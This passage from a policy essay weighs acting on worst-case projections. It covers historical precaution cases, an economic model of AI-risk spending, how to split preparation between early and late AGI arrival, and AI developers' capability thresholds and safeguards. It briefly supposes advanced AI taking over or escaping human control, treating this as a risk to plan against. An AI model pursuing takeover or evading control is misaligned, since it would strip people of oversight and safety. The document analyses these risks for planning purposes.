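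| Data centres | Over 200 gigawatts of requests in Texas | Still deciding | Not yet known | Remove duplicates and charge for reserved capacity |

The highest projection was far too high in the four finished cases where planners acted on it, and roughly right in the one where they did not, Fukushima. This record looks less bad for high projections when losses are compared, because Fukushima cost more than 200 times as much as the ventilator programmes. If the two decisions had been equally typical of their kind, a country could have afforded many unused ventilators for each meltdown it avoided.

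In most of the cases, planners could have done better by dividing the commitment into a part that they had to begin at once, such as ordering vaccine, and a part that could wait, such as injecting it. Choosing a different forecast was hardly ever the better plan. The Thames Estuary plan divides its flood defences into work to begin now and work that can wait. The Supply System did the reverse when it combined five plants into one commitment, and so did TEPCO when it treated a sea wall as the main alternative to doing nothing.

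Two of the cases also support Sunstein's point that precautions can do harm. The vaccine paralysed some people, and the missiles may have led the other side to build more of its own. In both cases planners weighed the disaster of preparing too little against only the expense of preparing too much, and the other harm from preparing too much became clear later. Planners who rely on the highest projection should therefore put as much effort into estimating the harm from unneeded preparation as into imagining the disaster.

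### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or cost a great deal. Suppose 100 owners of dangerous plants each ignore a warning that has a 2% chance of coming true. On average, two of them will have a disaster, and investigators will find that each had ignored a warning. Nobody will investigate the other 98, so someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that ignored warnings usually come true.

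Successful precautions get even less attention. The Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the same coast as Fukushima, also received a higher tsunami estimate in the years before 2011. Its owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps to 6.1 metres and finished most of the work only months before the disaster. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres, enough of the pumps kept running, and the reactor shut down safely. The case is little known outside Japan. Because attention is so uneven, the five cases cannot show how often high projections come true or how often acting on them is worthwhile. To estimate either, someone would have to collect every warning of a certain kind, including those that led to nothing.

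A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was right. Suppose one expert in 1976 put the chance of a pandemic that winter at 2% and another put it at 20%. The first gave a 98% chance of no pandemic and the second gave 80%, so the fact that none occurred favours the first expert by only about 1.2 to one. It would take about a dozen such winters to favour the first by ten to one. Ford's critics were right about the outcome, but that is very weak evidence that they were right about the odds.

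## How unequal the costs are for advanced AI

In the evaluation-teams example, a missing team costs nine times as much as an unneeded one. That ratio is invented, and a different one could change the plan under every rule except maximin. Few economists have tried to estimate the real ratio for AI. The most detailed attempt is Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), in which he asks how much of its income a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, is now on leave at Anthropic, but he wrote the paper before he went there, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*.

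### What it is worth to avoid a 1% risk of death

American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, an airbag that adds $500 to the price of a car is worth having if it lowers the owner's chance of dying by at least one in 20,000.

Jones applies the same valuation to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on the enormous stakes of Pascal's mugging.

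The 1% is a benchmark rather than an estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38%, and the same calculation then gives $38,000 per person.

### How much risk the money removes

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme can promise to do. Jones therefore adds an assumption about how well spending works. His formula amounts to this:

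remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and n is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The parameter ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a year of GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's worth would lower it to 0.625%. He gives no evidence for these values of φ and ξ, but he tests many others.

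If the danger arrives in ten years, the model's best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
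| A year of GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In the fifth row, more effective spending lowers the best amount because less money achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. The best amount is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this happens if the risk is only 0.1%, or if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value.

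Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so it was almost never a small positive amount. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

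The claim about "most scenarios" has the same weakness as counting futures in robust decision making. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has shown that every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 is equally likely.

The March 2025 version of the model also seems to mix up its units. It counts the value of removing the risk, which is a single sum, once in each of the ten years. In the baseline, spending a full year of GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Yet the model's recommended spending is more than one and a half years of GDP. If the costs and benefits are in the same units, the first dollar brings back only about 40 cents, and the best spending in the baseline is zero. The risk would have to be above about 2.4% to justify any spending. By a rough calculation, spending would then be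 justified in only about 15% of the simulated runs, instead of 67%.

The simpler calculation at the start of the paper does not have this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of it. Under the baseline assumptions it would remove only about a thirtieth, but those assumptions also imply that the first billion dollars of safety research achieves hardly more than a later billion. In a small field with many untested ideas, the first billion probably achieves much more.

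### The comparison with Covid

Jones supports his argument with the pandemic, when Americans cut back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP. If that was reasonable, he suggests, a similar effort against a risk at least as large may be too.

He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In a 2020 paper, he and two co-authors estimated that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would otherwise kill 0.44% of the population. That estimate is not an independent check on the AI figures, because it relies on similar values for a human life.

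The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the lost 4% prevented, which matters more here than the roughly 0.3% of the population who died despite it. At $10 million a life, the loss of about $3,400 per person was worthwhile if it prevented at least about 115,000 American deaths. Many people could protect themselves from Covid by staying at home, but AI safety research protects people whether or not they pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. Staying at home also meant giving up useful activity, so it is a better precedent for restricting AI than for paying people to test it.

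### Working backwards from the price

A break-even analysis starts with a programme's cost and calculates how much good the programme must do to be worth it, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how well it will work. In March 2026, RAND applied this method to a large national investment in research on trustworthy, safe and secure AI. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the analysis tests whether the investment could be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

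Suppose a federal programme costs $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the programme breaks even when it prevents the equivalent of 1,000 American deaths. If the risk of extinction is 1%, it has to remove 1/3,400 of that risk to break even. If the risk is 3%, the median AI expert's figure in the tournament, it has to remove about 1/10,000. If the risk is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure, it has to remove about 1/1,300.

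These calculations leave out all smaller benefits. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites earlier RAND work describing plausible AI incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing ten incidents that cost $1 billion each, even if AI never came close to killing everyone. The Federation of American Scientists adds that unreliable AI reduces beneficial uses. Research that proves unnecessary for preventing a catastrophe might still help a hospital use AI safely, so its excess cost is less than its price.

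Current spending on some preparations is tiny by this standard. The American government's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At the value American agencies place on a life, the centre is worth its budget if it prevents one death a year.

### What too much caution costs

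Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), is about the benefits people would lose without AI. Jones considers how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, and concludes that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

The 2025 paper's formula for how much people value income helps explain this. Each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 22% more valuable. A person should therefore accept at most an 18% risk of death to get it. Longer lives bring a larger gain, because people can enjoy an extra year about as much as the one before. If AI doubled the years people had left, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking, even without any extra wealth. These percentages come from the 2025 formula, not the earlier paper.

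The same formula gives a rough cost for delay. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, and a government holds it back for one year. Income in every later year would then be about 7% lower than without the delay. Most of that loss would fall on people already much richer than today, so over 40 years it would be equivalent to losing about $43,000 per person at present incomes. If AI would also have halved the death rate, the delay would lead to about 1.5 million more American deaths, a loss equivalent to another $44,000 per person. Both figures assume that AI brings its full benefits at once. New treatments take years to test and reach patients, so the real cost is probably lower.

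Several other costs have supporting arguments but few measurements. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to AI company employees who want governments to "pace" the most advanced AI development. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and worry that badly designed rules could slow the spread of useful AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or concentrate power in a few firms.

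Fixed compliance costs could contribute to that concentration. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, about OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Applying the rule only to developers above a certain size would spare most start-ups, but it would give companies just below the limit a reason not to grow past it.

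Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who directs its centre on AI and security, accepts that AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks can also help defenders. But he expects attackers to benefit more in the near term, because defenders will need time to catch up. If he is right, delaying public release does some good, but banning the tools for everyone could leave defenders unprepared when attackers get them. Letting trusted defenders use the tools first would keep much of the benefit of delay while giving them time to prepare.

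Such a delay gives only temporary protection. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that once one developer has demonstrated an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more people have a reason to acquire it. If a dangerous ability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.2 million in four years. Restricting access for those four years is useful mainly if people use the time to build defences.

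Rival countries make halting AI development riskier. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), RAND vice president Jim Mitre argues that a moratorium would deal with the danger of a rogue AI but might let China or another country get ahead and perhaps use the technology as a weapon. He warns that going faster also has a risk, because a crash programme to build AI first might provoke China into a race.

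Jackson answers part of this objection. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it afterwards to a marathon, in which a country's success depends on the benefits minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that manages these risks well could eventually overtake one that developed the technology first. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios rather than historical evidence, and his argument supports managing AI risks more than it supports halting development. Managing those risks well would not help a country whose rival used an early lead to disable its defences.

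### Cheap preparation and costly restriction

Much of the disagreement about the cost of caution comes from treating all precautions alike. A government that hires too many evaluators, runs unnecessary tests or monitors AI accidents that never become serious wastes the money it spends on them. If it needlessly delays or bans a useful technology, people lose its benefits. These measures have different critical ratios, so the same forecast can justify one and not another.

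The table compares four measures, valuing each life at $10 million. The figures in the third column are guesses. The last column shows how likely extinction would have to be without the measure for the measure to be worthwhile.

| Measure | Cost per American | Share of the danger removed | Risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion research programme | $29 | One thousandth | 0.3% |
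| 1% of GDP for ten years | $8,500 | One tenth | 0.85% |
| One-year delay that costs only growth | $43,000 | One tenth | 4.3% |
| One-year delay that also costs lives | $87,000 | One tenth | 8.7% |

The critical ratio is 1 minus the last column, so it is about 0.997 for the research programme and 0.91 for the most costly delay. A planner who accepted the median superforecaster's 0.38% would fund the programme but none of the other measures. At the median AI expert's 3%, spending 1% of GDP a year would also be worthwhile, and at 5% the cheaper delay would be too. (These forecasts cover different periods, so the comparison is only approximate.)

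The ratio also changes as spending grows. The first evaluation team may find faults that nobody has looked for, while the thousandth may repeat others' work. If a tenth $10 billion programme removes only 10% as much danger as the first, the risk must be 3% instead of 0.3% to justify it.

Fist and colleagues use a similar distinction. They recommend measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Their 23 proposals include giving the government more information about automated research and developing ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement. Preparation also reduces the harm from a later restriction. Their preferred way to slow AI is to set danger thresholds in advance and encourage companies that cross one to move resources away from the riskiest research. They think this will be impossible without preparation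 now, and an unprepared government might have to choose between a crude ban and doing nothing.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends measures to avoid a strategic disaster without trying to win the race to advanced AI or restrict its pace. This approach keeps the excess cost low, but it gives less protection if the danger comes from development itself, because a country that is better prepared for accidents could still lose control of an AI system it should not have built.

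### When too much caution costs more

For all four measures in the table, too little caution costs more than too much if the measures work as well as assumed. But if a one-year delay removes less than about 0.9% of the danger, an unnecessary delay costs more than failing to delay when the danger is real, even in the case where lost growth is the only cost of delay. A delay could remove that little danger if a government stopped AI companies from releasing models but let the same research continue in secret, or if everyone spent the year waiting instead of improving safeguards.

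A restriction can also increase the danger. Suppose two countries are developing AI and each adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, for a total of 2%. If one country stops, and its rival is less careful when it leads and adds 2.5 points, the total rises to 2.5%. The first country then has no reason to stop alone, though both would be safer if they stopped together.

A permanent ban is the hardest restriction to justify, because it gives up more the greater AI's potential benefits are. If AI would double people's remaining years, a planner who counts only people alive today should support a permanent ban only if the risk of extinction is above 50%. If AI would bring only unlimited wealth, the threshold is about 18%.

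Preparation can also be a bad choice. More money achieves nothing if nobody knows how to make the technology safer, and research could do more harm than good if criminals learn from it how to misuse AI. But if ordinary staff and testing turn out to be a bad choice, most of the loss is usually the money spent on them.

Giving weight to future generations raises the cost of extinction much more than the cost of a short delay. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the value of avoiding extinction. But people born in the next century would lose little if AI arrived a year later.

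## Preparing for early or late arrival of advanced AI

An institute that funds 100 evaluation teams is also ready if it needs only 40, but preparing for advanced AI to arrive early does not prepare for a late arrival in the same way. A plan built around the companies, technology and politicians of 2027 may be of little use in 2045, and slow projects may not finish in time if AI arrives early. Governments, funders and researchers who think both dates are possible therefore have to divide their effort between the two.

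### The argument for acting as if AI will come soon

Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for preparing early in the sixth chapter of their RAND report on forecasting AGI. If AI that transforms society arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050 and people started preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

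Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The chapter gives no figures for either kind of loss, so its case for early preparation relies only on argument.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives two further reasons to work on early arrival, even if it is unlikely. People can better foresee what would help if AI arrives early, because technology and institutions will be closer to today's. Less work will also have been done before an early arrival, so each extra year of work on that scenario should achieve more.

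The second reason depends on diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Because the uncertainty is so wide, Cotton-Barratt assumes the chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to that chance. If people have time for 1,000 researcher-years of work before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, an extra researcher-year raises the chance of success about ten times as much in the early case.

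Cotton-Barratt compared arrival within 20 years with arrival in the 50 years after that. His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (usefulness of today's work if early ÷ its usefulness if late) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Together, these make early work about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely.

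His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work in this model.

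Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded only weakly that early scenarios deserved more attention. His colleagues disagreed widely. In the first model, taking the lowest estimate of each ratio makes early work about an eighth as valuable as late work, and taking the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. The estimates date from 2015, when few people worked on AI safety. If many people have since accepted the argument and moved to early scenarios, those scenarios are less neglected and the argument is weaker.

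### Dividing a budget

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. The same effort does three times as much good in the early case, perhaps because the danger is greater or because researchers can see better what will help. Returns are logarithmic in both cases. If *x* is the share of the budget that goes to the early case, the expected benefit, apart from a constant, is:

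0.2 × 3 × ln(*x*) + 0.8 × ln(1 − *x*)

The best split is the one at which moving another dollar from one side to the other makes no difference:

0.6 ÷ *x* = 0.8 ÷ (1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43

The early case should get about 43% of the budget. That is more than twice its probability, but it still leaves most of the money for the late case. The table shows the best share for other assumptions.

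| How much more good the same effort does if AI comes early | 5% chance of early arrival | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 10 times as much | 34% | 71% | 91% |

Small departures from the best split reduce the benefit only slightly. In the main example, an even split does as much good as the best split of a budget 1% smaller. Giving the early case only 20% is like losing about 13% of the budget, and giving it 90% is like losing about half.

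If returns did not diminish, and every dollar did as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to the late case, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. The logarithm also accounts for neglect, since it makes a dollar worth more where fewer dollars are spent. A planner who raised the factor of three because early scenarios get less work would be counting neglect twice.

The 43% applies to total spending by all funders, including money that arrives later. Suppose the field has 100 million dollars now and expects another 50 million for the late case after the early date has passed. The early case should then get 43% of 150 million, or 64 million of today's money. If the field expects more than about 133 million later, all of today's money should go to the early case. Existing spending can instead favor the late case. If other funders already spend 60 million of their 90 million on the early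 case, a new funder with 10 million should put all of it into the late one.

Leaving preparation for late arrival to later funders makes sense only for work that can wait. Some work has to begin early, because people who will be senior officials or experienced researchers in 2040 have to start their careers well before then.

### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against putting too much weight on early arrival. Money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for present problems. Badly designed rules may do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the research projects they discouraged. They also worry, as critics of Pascal's mugging do, that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. However, a planner who states a probability and a ratio of costs can tell when to stop adding precautions.

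Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are worthwhile whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other measures, such as strict near-term safety requirements for early arrival or waiting to see what happens to jobs for late arrival, make sense only if AI arrives when expected. They want governments to state such assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

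They then match the timing of each kind of policy to what it responds to:

- Security policies should respond to what AI systems can do, even before companies release them. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. These policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared costs much more than building test facilities too early.
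- Support for research, computing and training should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, since stopping and starting wastes money.
- Policies on jobs can respond to measured changes in employment and wages, but governments need years to set up the benefits and retraining that they would then expand.

The advice on security is sensible, but Sarma and colleagues don't say how likely a date must be to count as plausible. Without a cutoff, the earliest forecast anyone offers determines the policy. The critical ratio can supply a cutoff. For example, if preparing too late is nine times as bad as preparing too early, the cutoff is the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival.

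The bigger difficulty is that measures which help in every case may not be enough in the most dangerous one. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this problem about his own recommendations. He had been calling for independent testing of AI, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and tighter security at AI companies. He regarded these as "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. (Investment in electricity may not qualify, since capacity can be overbuilt, as it was by utilities in the 1970s.) But if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027, he thought these steps would almost certainly be insufficient.

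The stronger steps Clark considered would be damaging if advanced AI came late. Extreme security could make working at an AI company so unpleasant that it slowed progress, and companies might later abandon it and end up less secure when the danger came. Compulsory testing before release would add delays and could provoke a political backlash. Clark has an interest in the answer because such rules would bind his employer, but he is right that a planner cannot avoid the choice by picking only popular measures. Two months earlier, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had made a related complaint that nobody had published a plan adequate to the stakes. He thought AI might replace top researchers at the leading laboratories by 2027.

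Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposals would not be ready if advanced AI arrived before 2030, and advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly.

### Hedging and betting

Toby Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and the widest range of those discussed here. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. If his range leaves a 10% chance on each side, a planner who accepted it and used the nine-to-one ratio would want security measures ready by about 2029, nine years before the median.

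Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which he describes as giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. Betting on early arrival means acting as if it were going to happen. In the budget example, spending 43% of the budget on a case with a 20% chance is a hedge, and spending 90% is a bet.

He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly and that some may have started to bet, though he admits that nobody can see all of their work well enough to be sure. If he is right, the same forecast supports opposite advice for the two groups, because the advice depends on the total effort devoted to each case.

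In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median had not changed, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He agreed that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice to take up only projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather some people specialise in preparing for early arrival and others for late. For example, a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away.

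Specialising works well in the budget example. A field of 1,000 people can easily have 430 working on one problem and 570 on another, whereas a researcher who splits every week between two unrelated problems may do neither properly. Someone still has to keep track of the totals, and nobody does this for AI safety.

Ord also objects to choosing the plan that minimises regret, a rule that would settle the matter without probabilities. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the interview, lists choosing such a plan over one that maximises impact as a common error.

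### Does an early arrival give people more influence?

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the factor in the budget example should be three, or even above one. It considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it examines how much good people could do if that date were correct, leaving aside how likely it is.

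Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would then be good. Two Forethought researchers therefore estimated how good the future would be on each timeline if AI does not take over. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching something close to the best possible future, and estimated the chance of that in four steps, each conditional on the ones before. The table gives each researcher's estimates.

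| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes control of nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four steps | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

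By these estimates, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. (The note gives 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045, but the percentages in the table multiply to 0.16 and 0.042. The first researcher's ranking of the three dates is the same either way, and the second's values for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal.) On the 2027 timeline, a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power. On the 2045 timeline, China is more likely to lead, and both researchers expect that to make extreme concentrations of power more likely. Readers who don't share that view of China would rate late arrival higher.

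The figures are almost entirely judgement. The first researcher calls several of them "illegible guesses", and the second is especially unsure about the last step. Their estimates of the chance that enough powerful people would have good values differ more than threefold. If the last two steps were as likely in 2035 as in 2027, the advantage of 2035 would shrink from 30–50% to about 4–6%. Both researchers acknowledge that they could easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. They think the exercise is useful mainly as a reminder to consider how good the future would be as well as how much risk people can remove.

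The reminder does change the budget example. Suppose effort removes three times as much risk if AI comes early, but the future that effort saves is then worth less, by the ratio Forethought estimates. The advantage of effort in the early case falls from a factor of three to about 2 or 2.3, and that case's share of the budget falls from 43% to between 33% and 37%.

Forethought suggests that different people plan for different timelines. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start now should probably focus on the early case, because there is little time to train anybody else. Funders should aim closer to 2035. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but a slower transition would give them time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. People trying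 to improve the future by working on problems other than AI takeover, such as coups, should look furthest ahead, towards 2045. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

Funders also must choose how fast to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants the best chance of a good outcome. For a problem of medium difficulty, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year in the 2020s if the median arrival date is 2030, about 12% for 2040, and about 10% for 2050. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. Like Charles Jones's spending model, this one depends on guesses about what money can achieve. Cook and Corlouer also found that the best schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than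 spending each year's investment returns and keeping the capital.

A funder might expect advanced AI to arrive early but save for a late arrival because they think the early case is hopeless. The model only occasionally supported this choice, mainly when success was unlikely if AI arrived soon but a few decades of preparation would sharply improve the odds.

### If the early date passes

A funder that spends 30% of its capital a year has about a quarter left after four years, before investment returns. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, the funder has much less to spend in the later years, when Ord forecasts that it is more likely to arrive.

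People who warned of an early date may also lose their audience, and Cotton-Barratt noticed that this can happen even when the warning was justified. Someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance should expect it not to happen, and once it hasn't, most people will think the chance was always zero. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. Clark worries that dramatic demonstrations of particular dangers could make officials less willing to listen next time and might also give criminals ideas.

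Whether the risk to credibility is worth taking depends on its size. Suppose a loud campaign naming an early date raises effort on the early case by 30% but reduces effort on the late case if the date passes. With the figures from the budget example, the campaign does more good than harm unless it cuts effort on the late case by more than about 18%. Nobody has measured either effect. Advocates can reduce the risk by publishing a range of dates with probabilities, as Ord does, though he warns that people feel entitled to start complaining once any named year arrives.

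Work that nobody started is the hardest loss to make up. Ord's examples are founding a research field, building an organisation, training students, finishing a doctorate and rising through a government department. Forethought adds supporting politicians early in their careers and helping an AI safety community grow in China. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of specialists. A government that wanted such specialists in 2026 could not have produced them in a year.

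Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The book is then a better choice than a quick project if, before this discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. For an author who put the chance at 60%, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which is sometimes a stronger reason to choose a quick project than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

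Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AI might come too soon, and he is now glad he wrote it. His examples are mostly successes, and hindsight makes starting them look safer than it was. But changing plans with every new forecast is also risky. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video explaining why many experts had moved their dates later over the previous year, and that by the time he published it they were moving them earlier again. A student who left a doctorate each time the dates moved closer, and returned each time they moved further away, would not have finished it.

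## When AI developers apply safeguards before they are sure

A company that has just trained a new AI model needs to determine whether the model already has a dangerous ability, rather than forecast when one will arrive. Test results often conflict, and the company has to choose its safeguards before anyone can settle the question. The highest projection here is the most alarming credible assessment of what the model can do.

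### The probability behind "cannot rule out"

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. A model reaches Anthropic's "CBRN-3" threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. A Critical model could find such flaws and ways to exploit them in many of the best-defended systems without human help.

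The thresholds need a rule for doubtful cases. Under the policy Anthropic followed in May 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. OpenAI has acted on a similar principle. This approach resembles strong versions of the precautionary principle, because the developer has to show that a model is safe enough without the safeguards. But it is much less restrictive than a ban, since the company can still release the model.

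Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, because no test gives complete certainty, so in practice there has to be a cutoff. Suppose a developer adds safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. It is then willing to act on a 5% chance of danger, which makes sense if a missing safeguard is 19 times as bad as an unneeded one (a critical ratio of 0.95). A developer that waited until it was 95% sure the model was above the threshold would be treating an unneeded safeguard as 19 times as bad as a missing one, which few people would defend where biological weapons are concerned.

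Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a percentage for "sufficiently far", but the standard does exempt some models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI ruled out a High cybersecurity rating for several models before it could no longer do so.

### Two decisions about biological weapons

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also noted that testing takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. A developer that waits for a definite answer will therefore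 wait longest for the models closest to the threshold.

Anthropic could act quickly because, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to prepare the stronger safeguards in advance for its next top model, whether or not that model needed them. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

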